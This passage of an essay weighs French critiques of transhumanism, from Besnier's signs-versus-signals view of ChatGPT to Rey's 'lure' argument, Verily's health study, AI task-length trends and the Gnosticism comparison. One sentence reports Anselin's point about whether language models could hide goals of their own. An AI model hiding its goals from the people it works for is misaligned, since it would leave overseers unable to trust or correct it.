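In the 2019 text, Besnier objects even to the word "repair" when the subject is a living human being. He prefers "care", because one repairs machines. He told Hannoun that doctors now talk of repairing rather than caring, and that there is a growing temptation to use a deficiency that needs repair as an occasion for augmentation. Doctors prescribe the drug modafinil, for example, to people with narcolepsy, who fall asleep uncontrollably, but healthy people also take it to stay awake and work.

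### Signs, signals and ChatGPT

Besnier worries more about inner life than about hips, and he explains why by distinguishing *signs* from *signals*. A sign, such as a question or a letter, invites other signs in return and so opens a dialogue. A signal, such as a red light, calls for behaviour rather than a reply. Besnier thinks digital culture is reducing language to signals, because it constantly prompts people to react, as when someone breaks off a conversation to look at a buzzing phone. This worries him because inner life depends on the ability to stand back from such prompts.

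The philosopher André Comte-Sponville, who directs the Institut Diderot, asked Besnier how this applied to ChatGPT. He had asked it for a magazine article, which was flat but not stupid, and a love poem to his wife, which was no masterpiece but not absurd either. It troubled him that a program with no consciousness could do the job. Besnier answered that ChatGPT might be a way to test his distinction. He said that the machine has stored a huge quantity of words, calculates which are statistically likely to go together, and strings them together so that we believe there is meaning. On this account, each word triggers the next in the same way that the red light triggers the brake.

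Besnier changes the meaning of "signal" in this answer. A red light is a signal because of its effect on the driver who receives it. With ChatGPT, the machine is what reacts, and the user who receives its message is free to reply, object or ask for more. The chatbot's answers are therefore signs by Besnier's first definition. This is clearer in late 2026 than it was in May 2023, since chatbots now often ask what the user meant before they start work, point out a flaw in a plan, or return to something the user mentioned an hour earlier.

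His account of the mechanism has the same fault as Sadin's, in that it leaves out the internal representations that language models appear to build. *Robots parleurs* (Anselin, 2026), a review of Thibaut Giraud's book *La Parole aux machines*, describes a model that researchers trained only on written records of chess games, with no board and no rules. Inside the network they found artificial neurons whose activity varied with whether a piece stood on a given square. To test whether this was a coincidence, they changed the values of those neurons, and the model then played as if the piece were gone. A program that had only learned which move tends to follow which would have no such record of the position to alter. Giraud takes this as evidence that language models build internal representations of what their text is about.

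Besnier also says that artificial intelligence lacks a kind of intelligence that nobody mentions, the capacity to resist one's automatisms. Psychologists measure something close to this in people with trick questions. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball seems to cost ten cents, but it costs five. In 2023, Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski put new versions of such questions to a series of language models. Several of the earlier models gave the tempting wrong answer, as people often do, but GPT-4 got nearly all of them right. Newer models work through a problem at length before they reply and often abandon their first attempt, and they have solved mathematical problems that nobody had solved before. So machines can resist an automatism, if that means overruling the first answer that comes up. But Besnier also describes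 it as resisting an instinct, and the test doesn't apply to language models in that sense, because they have no hunger or fear to master.

Besnier uses poetry as his example of the human gift for doing things that serve no purpose. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, showed ordinary readers poems by well-known poets alongside imitations by an early version of ChatGPT. The readers guessed the origin slightly worse than chance and on average rated the imitations higher. So ordinary readers can't find what Besnier cares about in the words on the page. But he was talking about the act of writing, which comparing texts can't measure. The program wrote its poems because researchers asked for them, while a man might labour over bad verses for his wife.

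Such results can refute a claim about what machines can do, but they don't show whether anyone means the words. The philosopher John Searle devised his Chinese room to separate these questions. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a closed room and uses a book of instructions to answer Chinese messages so well that people outside believe he understands them. Searle concluded that perfect answers don't prove understanding. Giraud objects that Searle looks at the wrong thing. The man is only one part of a system, and it might make sense to say that the whole system of man, room and book understands. Giraud is a functionalist, meaning that he takes a belief or a desire to be whatever plays a certain role in producing behaviour and other mental states, in neurons or in silicon. Neither his reply nor a better chatbot will persuade a reader who rejects functionalism that a machine understands.

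Giraud also complains that some defenders of human uniqueness announce that a machine will never do a certain thing and, when it does, fall back on a difference that no one can describe. Besnier can avoid this by dropping his claims about word statistics and automatisms and keeping his claim that a sign needs somebody who intends it. Anselin thinks that this claim is still open. He says that if speaking requires an intention, lived experience and a place in social practices, it is unclear whether machines speak, and he cites the philosopher Éloïse Boisseau's warning that we credit the program with an intelligence that lies in what we do with its output. He also notes that Giraud describes language models as simulators rather than agents, and so has trouble explaining how they could hide goals of their own. Anselin sees them instead as complex statistical systems that give unpredictable results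 when conditions change, which he says could be just as dangerous in practice.

### Heirs of the Enlightenment?

Some transhumanists want to do without language. Besnier cites Kevin Warwick, a British cyberneticist with a chip in his arm, who blames language for disagreement and lies and hopes to connect brains directly. Besnier thinks such a project breaks with humanity, whereas progress, as the eighteenth century understood it, was continuous and kept humanity's chances intact. He therefore insists that transhumanists are not heirs of the Enlightenment. They are waiting for a mutation, such as a machine becoming conscious of itself, and he says every mutation involves a break. He considers their claim to be heirs of the Enlightenment a fallacy that helps them impose their ideas.

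Besnier had been less categorical four years earlier, in the 2019 text. There he conceded that transhumanism is in line with the ideals of modernity, because both refuse to let nature dictate our fate. But he said that modernity, unlike transhumanism, kept us in continuity with nature, and he gave Condorcet as his example.

Condorcet, a mathematician and revolutionary who died in prison in 1794, is an awkward example for Besnier. Bostrom (2005), in *A history of transhumanist thought*, quotes Condorcet's last book, which asks whether it would be absurd to expect a time when people die only from extraordinary accidents or from wearing out more and more slowly. Condorcet did not expect immortality, but he thought the average lifespan might have no specific limit. Researchers on ageing tell investors much the same today, though their methods differ. Bostrom traces transhumanism further back,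 to Pico della Mirandola's oration of 1486, in which God tells man to shape himself, and to Francis Bacon's plan to master nature through experiment. He gives Nietzsche's superman a smaller place than one might expect, because Nietzsche had in mind the personal growth of exceptional individuals, and he considers transhumanism closer to John Stuart Mill.

Bostrom was himself a leading transhumanist when he wrote this, so he had an interest in finding the movement respectable ancestors. The historian Zoltán Boldizsár Simon, writing on the blog of the *Journal of the History of Ideas*, calls such histories the autobiography of transhumanism and doubts that they are the best way to understand it. He looks instead at what transhumanists hope for. In his account, Enlightenment thinkers wanted a betterment *of* the human condition, whereas transhumanists want something better *than* the human condition.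 He finds both ideas in the movement's list of frequently asked questions, which defines transhumanism first as the aim of improving the human condition and then as the study of technologies that will let us overcome fundamental human limitations. He adds that Kant and Condorcet expected humanity to improve over the course of history through better political constitutions, while transhumanists look forward to an unprecedented event.

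Simon's argument is the best support Besnier has, and it fits some transhumanists much better than others. Kurzweil's merger with godlike machines would be without precedent. But Bostrom reports that transhumanists disagree about the Singularity, and that some think AI will probably never bring very sudden change. He also quotes the biologist Julian Huxley, who in 1957 defined transhumanism as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". The point about politics has exceptions too. One is Hughes, whom Besnier seems to remember sighing over consciousness. In *Problems of Transhumanism*, Hughes (2010) claims Condorcet as an "Enlightenment hero" and insists that technological progress depends on political progress and that neither is inevitable.

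Gradual change can also transform human life. Life expectancy at birth in France was under thirty years in the middle of the eighteenth century and is now over eighty, mainly because far fewer children die. An eighteenth-century mother might have found that as strange as many transhumanist proposals, but it came from sewers, vaccines and antibiotics, and nobody thinks it turned people into a new species. Besnier's claim that the break excludes the heritage therefore holds for people who want to leave the human condition in one leap, but not for those who want to go on extending life a few years at a time.

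Besnier's account of the leap is hard to reconcile with the publisher's summary of his *Demain les posthumains*. He says transhumanists can't bear what they have not chosen and want to manufacture human beings so as to leave nothing to chance. According to the summary, speculation about posthumans breaks with Descartes's ambition to make us masters of nature and opens onto an unpredictable world where human initiative is useless. Besnier may have two kinds of people in mind, those who want total control and those who long to be rid of it. If so, shame before well-designed objects would explain the first better than the second.

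Hottois answered this whole line of criticism in *Le transhumanisme est-il un humanisme ?* (2014) and in his 2013 article. He taught in Brussels until his retirement and died in 2019. Missa (2022) recalls in *Éloge de Gilbert Hottois* that science fiction had fascinated him since his youth. Hottois wanted to read the best transhumanist philosophers for their arguments. The preface to his 2017 book on transhumanism describes this as studying the movement for itself and not as the symptom of something else, which is nearly the opposite of Besnier's method.

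Hottois mainly argues that traditional humanism stopped too early. He writes that it takes account of history but hardly of evolution, and so accepts only two ways of making people better off, by changing their surroundings or through education, institutions and other work with words and symbols. After Darwin, he thinks, there is no reason to treat the present human body as finished. He sees human beings as natural cyborgs who have always lived by technique, and language as one technique among others. Besnier could not accept this view of language without giving up his case, because for him the exchange of signs is what makes a life human. This disagreement about language underlies most of their quarrel about the Enlightenment.

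Hottois also reports a reply by the American bioethicist Arthur Caplan to the idea that we should accept our nature as a gift. Caplan observed that a gift requires a giver, and that evolution is not a plausible one. Nobody owes thanks for the accident that killed the dinosaurs and made room for mammals. A believer can answer that God is the giver, but Besnier argues as a philosopher. He would have to explain why something no one gave us still deserves gratitude, or defend vulnerability on other grounds, for instance that people who need one another have reason to be kind.

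Hottois writes that "transhumanism properly understood" is a progressive humanism able to absorb the revolutions of science, but he admits that people could apply its evolutionary outlook blindly and end up in a barbaric posthuman world. To prevent this, he wants transhumanism to adopt some values of the religious, philosophical and secular humanist traditions, such as respect for persons and the refusal of avoidable suffering. This concedes a lot to Besnier, because it means the protection against barbarity has to come from the older traditions that Hottois found out of date.

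## What the promises are for: Rey on augmentation as a lure

Besnier looks for the appeal of transhumanism in the feelings of the people it attracts, while Rey asks who profits from its promises. In *Leurre et malheur du transhumanisme* (2018), Rey argues that the grandest of these promises will never come true but are still useful because they keep people attached to a technological way of life that they have begun to doubt. The *leurre* of the title is a decoy, originally the bunch of feathers a falconer uses to call back his bird.

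### Why the promises have to grow

Rey starts from Jean-François Lyotard's account, in *La Condition postmoderne* (1979), of how people lost faith in two stories that had justified modern science. In the first, science would free people from superstition and let them take charge of their lives. In the second, which inspired the nineteenth-century German universities, knowledge was the fulfilment of the mind. Both lost credibility in the twentieth century because science turned out to serve oppression as readily as freedom. Lyotard thought efficiency had replaced them, so that a technical move is "good" if it gets more out of less. In his Institut Diderot lecture, Rey adds that the old stories concerned humanity as a whole, while transhumanists speak to each person separately and never ask what a society of augmented people would be like.

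Rey (2020) argues in *Le serpenteau transhumaniste* that people who no longer equate innovation with progress may wonder whether it is worth wearing themselves out to keep up with it, and that such doubts are bad for consumption and growth. So the promises have to grow as confidence shrinks, until they cater to fantasies of omnipotence. According to the library summary of the 2020 edition of Rey's *Leurre et malheur du transhumanisme*, the promises must become more exorbitant as the world comes closer to collapse.

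Industry also has more technology than it has uses for. Rey's 2015–16 seminar talk, *The superman, a dream of the diminished man*, borrows Ellul's example of the aeroplane, which engineers built because they had engines too powerful for a car, not because they dreamed of flying like Icarus, as we like to think. For Rey, the human body is the last market that industry has left unexploited, and to open it, sellers must persuade people that their bodies are deficient. Technology has already made bodies seem deficient in some ways. Cars, for instance, spread towns out until people could no longer get around them on foot. *Engaño y daño del transhumanismo* (Barahona Plaza, 2021) quotes a passage from Rey's book in which he accuses economic powers of wanting to take people's bodies from them and sell them back in parts.

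Rey doesn't blame industry alone. A review in Inf'OGM, a French newsletter on genetically modified crops, *Le transhumanisme dévoile le leurre du Progrès* (2019), stresses his view that condemning the market is incoherent unless we also understand what in us creates the demand for it. The review also reports a parallel he draws with the promotion of those crops. Promoters said that the crops would begin a new era and end hunger, that farmers had been modifying plants since the Neolithic, and that nobody can stop progress. The first two claims are hard to reconcile, and some promoters of augmentation make a similar pair when they present it as both a revolution and a continuation of eyeglasses.

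### A useful promise can still be true

The lure argument began as a reply to the objection that transhumanist projects must be credible if large companies put money into them. Rey reasonably answers that investors make mistakes, and that a project can be worth funding because it helps business today, even if it never succeeds. *Transhumanisme*, an opinion piece in CNRS Le Journal, calls the same mechanism an "economy of promises", in which large investments are supposed to end disease, improve the brain and bring eternal youth.

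A company's interest in a promise is not evidence that the promise is true or false. Rey himself says in his lecture that the Americans went to the Moon to outdo the Soviets and that the mission had only symbolic value, yet the astronauts did land there. He therefore needs separate grounds for thinking that the transhumanists' promises are false.

Rey also needs evidence that the promises win consent, and he gives very little. If Google relied on transhumanism to reconcile the public to its products, we would expect it to advertise the fact. But Roux (2017), speaking for the French transhumanist association AFT-Technoprog in *Entre le désir d'améliorer l'homme et la peur de le perdre*, reports that Google's leaders avoid the word because it has such a bad name, even in the United States. People wanted smartphones for messages, maps and photographs, and companies didn't have to promise eternal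 life to sell them. Judging by the Pew surveys on living to 120 and on brain chips, most Americans don't find such promises attractive. Rey's explanation is more plausible for investors and research ministries, who do pay for distant goals, than for the general public.

### The brain as a computer

Rey also argues that the most spectacular promises, such as immortality and copying a mind onto a computer, come from engineers who see living things in terms of their own trade. People called the first electronic calculators electronic brains because the machines did work that only brains had done. Computer scientists later reversed the comparison and began to describe the brain as a "meat machine". If the brain is a computer, it seems natural to improve it by adding components or to move its contents elsewhere. Rey objects that this mistakes a metaphor for a fact. He adds that people think with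 their whole bodies, and that hormones, for example, play an essential part in decisions.

This is a fair criticism of a lot of loose talk. Engineers keep a computer's programs separate from its hardware so that the same program can run on another machine. Nobody designed the brain that way, and learning physically changes the connections between its cells. But Rey goes further and says that uploading a mind makes no sense to a real specialist on the brain. In 2025 Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues published a survey of 312 neuroscientists. The median estimate of the probability that a working emulation could in principle come from a preserved brain was about 40 per cent. That number is little more than an informed guess, but the people who gave it evidently thought the idea made sense. A simulation could also include hormones, though that would make it much harder to build.

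The objection has little bearing on artificial intelligence, because a program may plan or write software well whether or not the brain works like a computer.

### The monitored animal

Rey expects the promises to deliver far less than immortality. Aristotle called man a political animal, and Rey thinks technology is turning him into a *monitored animal*, permanently connected to a system that watches and guides him. His main example is Verily, Google's sister company for health. Google had formed alliances with drug companies such as Pfizer, Novartis and Sanofi, and Rey saw a plan to combine Google's data with the drug companies' ability to sell each person supposedly tailored products.

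In April 2017, Verily announced a four-year study with Duke University and Stanford that would follow about 10,000 people to find out how healthy people become ill (Fortune, *Alphabet’s Life Sciences Unit Launches Big Health Research Project*, 2017). According to Xconomy's *Verily’s Baseline*, volunteers would give blood, saliva, urine, tears and stool, let researchers examine their genes, wear a device on the wrist and sleep on a mattress with a sensor under it. One lead researcher described the cost only as "very expensive". Rey predicted that such projects would spread medication into every part of life and make people worry constantly about their health, when being truly healthy means not thinking about it.

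The study turned out smaller than planned. *The Project Baseline Health Study* set a goal of at least 10,000 participants, beginning with intensive measurement of the first 2,500. Six months after the launch, Stanford had enrolled its hundredth volunteer, according to Stanford Medicine's *Project Baseline seeks participants for study of health disease* (2017). A later paper from the project, *Identifying characteristics and clinical conditions associated with hand grip strength in adults*, gives 26 April 2019 as the last day of enrolment. Rey spoke three weeks later at the Paris conference from which his 2020 article comes, and the article still gives the figure of 10,000. Verily's promotional account, *From Baseline to Breakthrough*, puts the number enrolled at just over 2,500 and leaves out the original target. The company says that 94 per cent stayed for four years and that the data led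 to more than twenty publications. One of these found that walking more slowly can be an early sign of heart failure in people who have no symptoms yet.

Rey predicted real but modest benefits, and so far he is right. He was also right to look for a commercial purpose, because Verily now offers research customers a pool of volunteers it can contact again, which it calls a "persistent, reusable evidence engine". But the volunteers hardly fit his description of the monitored animal, since researchers observed them for a limited period and did not run their lives. Google's parent company, Alphabet, also gave up its controlling stake in the business when Verily raised $300 million in March 2026, as Verily announced in *Our Next Chapter* (2026).

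Rey's definition of health is also too simple. Someone with high blood pressure usually feels well and may not think about it until the first stroke. Checking it with a cuff and taking a cheap daily pill makes that person think about health a little more often but greatly reduces the danger.

His worry about dependence is stronger. He points out that the bank card and the mobile phone began as conveniences, but it soon became hard to live in society without them. Implants could become just as necessary, and people could not leave them at home. In the 2020 article he imagines the owners of the system putting down a revolt like that of the *gilets jaunes*, the French protesters of 2018, by remotely switching off functions people had come to rely on. In a milder case, patients have already become as dependent on a company as Rey feared, though it had no wish to control them. In 2022 Eliza Strickland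 and Mark Harris reported in *IEEE Spectrum* that more than 350 people had received artificial retinas from the American company Second Sight, which then ran short of money and stopped supporting them. Some of these patients lost their restored sight when a part failed.

### A break that needs everything else to go on

Rey's most original argument is that people who announce artificial superintelligence and cyborgs take the necessary supplies for granted. He says they extend the curves of past technological development over the coming decades, and so assume that investors will keep paying, that factories and shipping will keep running, and that energy and raw materials will stay plentiful and cheap. The break with the human condition therefore requires everything else to continue as before. Rey doubts that it will, citing financial crises, climate change and the collapse of ecosystems. He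 even thinks the idea of the Singularity reassures people. They sense, correctly in his view, that the world they know will not last much longer, and Kurzweil offers them a technological climax instead of a breakdown.

He ends the lecture with a story about Hillary Clinton. As First Lady, she visited a village in Bangladesh where women had bought cattle with small loans, and one of them asked her whether she had a cow. She didn't, and she didn't need one as long as every step in the supply chain from someone else's cow to her refrigerator kept working.

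The computer industry has links like this. Manufacturers melt silicon for chips in crucibles made from very pure quartz, most of which comes from around one small town, Spruce Pine in North Carolina. Hurricane Helene closed the mines there in September 2024, but they were working again within weeks. The episode supports Rey's claim that the chain is fragile, but not his expectation that it will break for good.

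The years since his lecture have tested his doubt about curves, at least for AI. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues at the evaluation group METR timed skilled people on mostly software tasks and then gave the tasks to AI models. The length of task that the best model could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from a few seconds to around an hour in early 2025. Extending that line gives eight or nine hours by the end of 2026. The best models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so on this question, the people who extended the curve were right over these seven years, despite a pandemic, a worldwide chip shortage and an energy crisis after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

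Rey was speaking of decades, however, and his point about material conditions still holds. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. In 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that their use would roughly double by 2030, but warned that delays in grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment were limiting growth. These are the difficulties of a fast-growing industry, which are different from the general collapse Rey has in mind. Such growth can't last forever, but a danger that needs only a few more years of it could arrive before it stops.

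### Implants and longer lives

Progress on the human body has been much slower. Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, said in January 2026 that 21 people had joined its trials. Most of its early volunteers were paralysed and used the device to control a computer by thought. At the University of California, Davis, Nicholas Card and colleagues gave an implant to a man who could barely speak because of motor neurone disease. They reported in 2024 that it turned his attempted speech into text with about 97 per cent accuracy. These remarkable achievements all restore abilities that illness or injury had taken away, and none has given a healthy person a new one.

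After Rey's lecture, Luc Perrinot, a doctor in the audience, said that every attempt to augment healthy people had completely failed. Rey replied that this was what he meant by a lure. Perrinot exaggerated, since doping works well enough for sports authorities to ban it. Rey uses doping as an example of an advantage that damages the user's health. For implants, though, Perrinot's remark still looks about right.

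Research on ageing has also produced more announcements than results. Google founded Calico in 2013 to work on the problem, and in January 2025 a drug it had developed with AbbVie failed in a trial against motor neurone disease. A year later the American company Life Biosciences received permission to try partial reprogramming, a technique meant to return old cells to a younger state, in people with damaged optic nerves. Drugs such as rapamycin lengthen the lives of mice, but nobody has yet lived longer than Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122. In 2024 S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues showed that life expectancy in the longest-lived countries had been rising more slowly since 1990. Rey called it obscene to announce the defeat of death while American life expectancy was falling. American life expectancy has since recovered, reaching a record 79 years in 2024.

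Rey names superintelligence and cyborgs in the same sentence, as two prophecies based on the same curves. The two have since diverged, so anyone who doubts, as he does, that people will live for a thousand years still has to consider the progress of AI separately.

### Augmentation for everyone

Not all transhumanists make the promises Rey attacks. Roux's association is the main one in France, though it had little more than a hundred members when he spoke in 2017. He is nearly as sceptical as Rey about its more famous allies. He argues that absolute immortality is a religious idea at odds with his materialism, because a mind that depends on finite matter can never be certain of lasting for ever. He doesn't support freezing the dead, and he suspects that an uploaded mind would be a different person from the original. He regards the Singularity as mainly a spiritual doctrine of the last days,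 and complains that its believers repeat like a mantra Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

Roux's own hopes are still large. In *« Sans limites »* (2021), Le Dévédec, who shares much of Rey's hostility to augmentation, quotes Roux as proposing "amortality", a life free of most disease and ageing that could last for centuries.

Roux accepts that in a very unequal society the powerful are likely to use any new technology first, and to strengthen their position with it. But he says that this has always been true of technology, and that it calls for political remedies. His association helped write a joint statement in Paris in November 2014, which James Hughes published. *Technoprogressive Declaration* (Hughes, 2014) calls for much more public research on ageing, universal access to any resulting treatments, and a guaranteed income.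 Rey is therefore wrong to say that for transhumanists the social question does not exist. According to Roux, internal surveys of the international movement after 2002 found that over 40 per cent of members shared this left-leaning position, while about 20 per cent were libertarians.

Rey knows about Technoprog and wonders whether its programme is silly or a cynical talking point. In his book, as Barahona Plaza quotes it, he calls it a sinister joke to preach unlimited technological development while trusting democracy to spread the benefits. His argument comes from Ivan Illich, the critic of industrial society, and the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy. They calculated a car's *generalised speed* by dividing the distance travelled by the total time spent driving and working to pay for the car.

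Suppose a car averages 50 kilometres an hour and costs 40 cents a kilometre. For each kilometre, a cleaner who earns 12 euros an hour spends just over a minute driving and another two minutes earning the money for it. Counting both gives a generalised speed of about 19 kilometres an hour, not much faster than a bicycle. A lawyer who earns 120 euros an hour reaches about 43 in the same traffic, more than twice the cleaner's speed. Rey expects augmentations to widen such gaps, and in the 2020 article he adds that people would have to keep paying for maintenance and updates.

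How far this applies depends on the price and on who pays it. It applies well to an implant with a monthly subscription but badly to a vaccine that a public health service gives to everyone, since the cleaner gets the same protection as the lawyer without working an extra hour. But free treatment does not make people equally healthy. The French statistics office, INSEE, found in 2018 that men in the richest 5 per cent of the population could expect to live 13 years longer than men in the poorest 5 per cent, although public insurance covers nearly everyone. Some of the gap comes from harder jobs and heavier smoking, and some arises because illness makes people poor. A universal right to longer life would leave those causes in place. Rey says that anyone who denies that augmentation will increase inequality is dishonest or blind, but Roux does not deny the danger. He thinks politics can contain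 it, whereas Rey holds that beyond a certain point technological development divides a society even when everyone has access to the technology.

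## Is transhumanism a religion? The comparison with Gnosticism

Rey calls the grandest transhumanist promises a lure. He and Besnier both think the desire these promises appeal to is very old, and they compare transhumanists with the Gnostics, members of early religious movements who held that the material world was a mistake.

### A botched world and a trapped spirit

Gnostic groups flourished in the second and third centuries, many of them among Christians. They disagreed about a great deal, but many of their writings tell a story similar to the one in the *Secret Book of John*. In it, a perfect God exists far above the world. A lower being who knows nothing of that God makes the visible world and boasts that he is the only god. He and his helpers also shape Adam, who cannot move until higher powers trick the maker into breathing divine power into him. Humans therefore carry something of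 the true God inside a body that the text calls a tomb. They escape by learning where they came from, and this saving knowledge is the *gnosis* that gave the movements their name.

Besnier sees the Gnostic idea of a botched creation in transhumanists' complaints about the body. In his 2023 lecture he says that we are born unfinished, fall ill, age and die, and that the Gnostics blamed this on a clumsy or malevolent craftsman, while transhumanists blame chance and evolution. The mind takes the place of the trapped spirit, because some transhumanists hope to copy it out of the brain. After the lecture, Comte-Sponville recalled telling Laurent Alexandre, who wrote a book on the death of death, that however good medicine became, a man who was burned alive, drowned or shot would still die. Alexandre, cornered, replied that the only way to be truly immortal was to turn the program in one's brain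 into digital files and put them in the cloud. In this comparison, engineering corresponds to the knowledge that brings salvation, and the Singularity to salvation itself.

Besnier adjusts the Gnostic story to fit transhumanism. He says the Gnostics hoped for a good divinity who would take up the work of creation again, but in most of the surviving texts, the hope is to leave the world, not to improve it. Rey is more careful. In the debate that the Institut Diderot published with his lecture, an economist asked him how committed transhumanists relate to the divine. Rey answered that the relation was plainly of a Gnostic type, but that the ancient Gnostics wanted to free the spirit from matter, whereas modern ones want to use technology to make matter obey the spirit completely. He still finds the old horror of flesh in the phrase "meat machine" and in the hope of what he calls *excarnation*,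 the mind's move into something inorganic.

### The serpent and the infant

Rey gives a fuller version in his 2020 article, which begins with Genesis. God makes man in his image, and Rey follows a Christian tradition that takes this as a call to become like God. Rey sees God's ban on the fruit of one tree as an extra gift to Adam. Adam loses nothing by it, since he can eat from all the other trees, and it teaches him that he can hold back. God's power always comes with wisdom and love, but human power often exceeds both, so people resemble God best when they refrain from some of what they could do.

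The serpent offers another way to be like God. He describes God as a jealous ruler who made the rule to protect his own position, and obedience as giving up the chance to be God's equal. Adam and Eve eat the fruit and do not become gods. Rey finds the same offer in transhumanism's call for people to augment themselves and leave the human condition behind. Some Gnostics held a view of God close to the serpent's. *The Testimony of Truth*, another text from Egypt, asks what kind of God would grudge Adam the fruit of knowledge.

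The Strasbourg theologian Capelle-Dumont (2017) had already used the serpent in much the same way in *Le transhumanisme*, where he accuses transhumanists of wanting to create, reveal and redeem themselves. He borrows a question from the Catholic writer Gustave Thibon: if science abolished death overnight, would a believer accept and stay apart from God indefinitely, or choose to die to meet him? This is a serious question for a Christian, but not for someone who expects nothing after death. Rey's reading could appeal to more people, because an atheist can also agree that holding back is sometimes a power. But Genesis specifies which tree is forbidden, while Rey would have to explain why a brain implant should be off limits and a new hip should not. In the debate he distinguishes going beyond certain limits from wanting to be done with limits altogether. The second describes Alexandre, but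 hardly someone who would like another thirty healthy years.

Rey uses a psychoanalytic argument from Christopher Lasch, the American historian who wrote *The Culture of Narcissism* (1979), to explain why such hopes keep coming back. In Lasch's account, a baby depends entirely on adults and imagines that they can satisfy every wish, so when it is hungry or in pain it concludes that they are refusing to help. It struggles to accept that the same parent comforts and frustrates it, and imagines two parents, one good and one bad. Rey illustrates this with a Philip K. Dick story in which an alien replaces a boy's father. Dick said that as a small child he had often felt that his own father was two people. According to Lasch, the Gnostics split God in the same way. They could not believe that a kind creator had made a world containing both pleasure and pain, so they blamed the world on evil powers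 and hoped to return to a state without that mixture.

Rey then adds technology to this account. The dependence he fears for his "monitored animal" puts adults back in the position of the baby. He thinks they make up for this with fantasies of unlimited power, and look to the same technology to fulfil them. He ends with a riddle from his schooldays that asks what is small, yellow and very frightening, and the answer is a chick with a machine gun.

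### Voegelin's modern Gnostics

Rey takes the phrase "modern Gnosticism" from the political philosopher Eric Voegelin. In *The New Science of Politics* (1952), Voegelin wrote that the essence of modernity was the growth of Gnosticism. He meant that modern movements try to achieve within history, by human effort, a perfection that Christians had expected only from God and beyond this world, an attempt he called *immanentisation*.

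*Voegelin Among the Machines*, an essay in VoegelinView, an online journal devoted to Voegelin's thought, applies the idea to Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit palaeontologist who believed that evolution was leading all minds towards a final unity he called the "Omega Point". The essay argues that Teilhard's admirers in computing came to expect human beings to bring about this unity themselves, by extending their nervous systems through electronic networks.

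Voegelin classed Puritans, positivists, Marxists and Nazis as Gnostics, so calling transhumanists Gnostics in his sense explains little about what is peculiar to them. He later said that a fuller analysis had to consider other influences, such as apocalyptic prophecy, although he kept the term.

### A heel is not a hammer

Bouziane Behillil, a lawyer in Rey's audience, asked him to say yes or no to whether transhumanism is a religion. Rey answered that it contained recycled religious elements of a Gnostic type, but that he did not think it should count as a religion.

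He took his reason from Arendt, who objected to sociologists calling anything a religion if it did something that religion used to do. She said that she sometimes drove a nail into the wall with the heel of her shoe, but this did not make the heel a hammer. The reasoning she criticised is still common. *Silicon Valley*, a Spanish-language case study in the sociology of religion, argues that the decline of spiritual ideas left a void, which the "Spirit of Silicon Valley" now fills with an ideology of salvation. Perhaps it does for some people, but that would not make it a religion, since others fill the same void with politics or gardening.

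Arendt's remark is awkward for Rey in one respect, because Voegelin published a book called *The Political Religions* in 1938. Rey can use both Arendt and Voegelin consistently if he compares what Gnostics and transhumanists believe, not what their beliefs do for them. His comparison then depends on whether the beliefs match.

Besnier is vaguer. He finds it hard to miss a "religious component" in transhumanism, and speaks of a "soft religiosity" among people who have lost confidence in human beings. He says it would be interesting to show that transhumanists want a mystical union with the whole, but he doesn't argue the point in the lecture.

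Sadin uses more religious language than either of them and means it less literally. The English extract from *La Silicolonisation du monde* has mock preachers and priests, a "Franciscan" dogma (a pun on San Francisco), and a Merlin in a Superman costume who delivers us from the anxieties of the age. The satire includes a serious complaint about evidence. He claims that no earlier industry relied so much on guesses about the future and so little on results, and that gurus supply the missing faith. This is doubtful as history, since Victorian promoters sold shares in many railway lines that they never built. He goes on to diagnose a mental illness, and the extract contains neither the bad creator nor the trapped spirit of Gnosticism. According to Deprez's review of Hottois's 2017 book, Besnier sees a return of Gnostic dualism, which he discusses in *Demain les posthumains*, while Sadin's concern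 in *L'Humanité augmentée* is that life is being turned into digital data. Objections to the Gnostic comparison therefore don't affect Sadin's argument.

### Do the beliefs match?

The most detailed test of the comparison is *Gnosis in Cyberspace?* (2005) by Oliver Krueger, a scholar of religion then at Heidelberg. Krueger examines four authors who look forward to human life inside computers: Minsky, Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the physicist Frank Tipler. The article appeared in a journal of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which Bostrom and Hughes founded, so the publisher had reason to welcome the result. But Krueger bases his argument on the four authors' books, and he complains that most of the critics who invoked Moravec had only mentioned his name.

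Krueger says that the Gnostics despised everything bodily, sex above all, whereas the four authors he discusses do not. Tipler assures his students that the computer-generated afterlife will include sex and that unrequited love will become requited. Moravec promises "incredible sex" without disease, unwanted pregnancy or jealous lovers. The four do want to be rid of the biological body, but only in the way that people replaced vinyl records with compact discs, without thinking that records were evil. Krueger calls their reasoning utilitarian, meaning that they judge bodies and machines by efficiency, especially by how fast each processes information.

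This is strong evidence against the horror of flesh that Rey describes, but it fits Lasch's psychology quite well, because Lasch's infant wants a paradise with all the pleasures of the body and none of the frustrations. In his lecture, Rey quotes an even clearer example from David Pearce, who founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom in 1998. Pearce foresees an age when "gradients of pleasure" will replace all unpleasant experience. But this wish need not be infantile, since a patient who asks for an anaesthetic also wants to be spared unpleasant experience, if only for an hour.

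Roux, the French transhumanist who calls the Singularity a spiritual doctrine of the last days, agrees with the critics that some of his allies are religious without knowing it. But he himself wants people to have new senses and new ways of living in a body, which someone disgusted by the body would be unlikely to want. He also thinks French critics misunderstand the word "posthuman". He says Americans use it for a greatly improved human being, while the critics imagine something that comes after humanity and must be inhuman. Some Americans do use it his way, but Moravec wrote in 1988 of a future in which our artificial offspring would have swept the human race away, and he looked forward to it.

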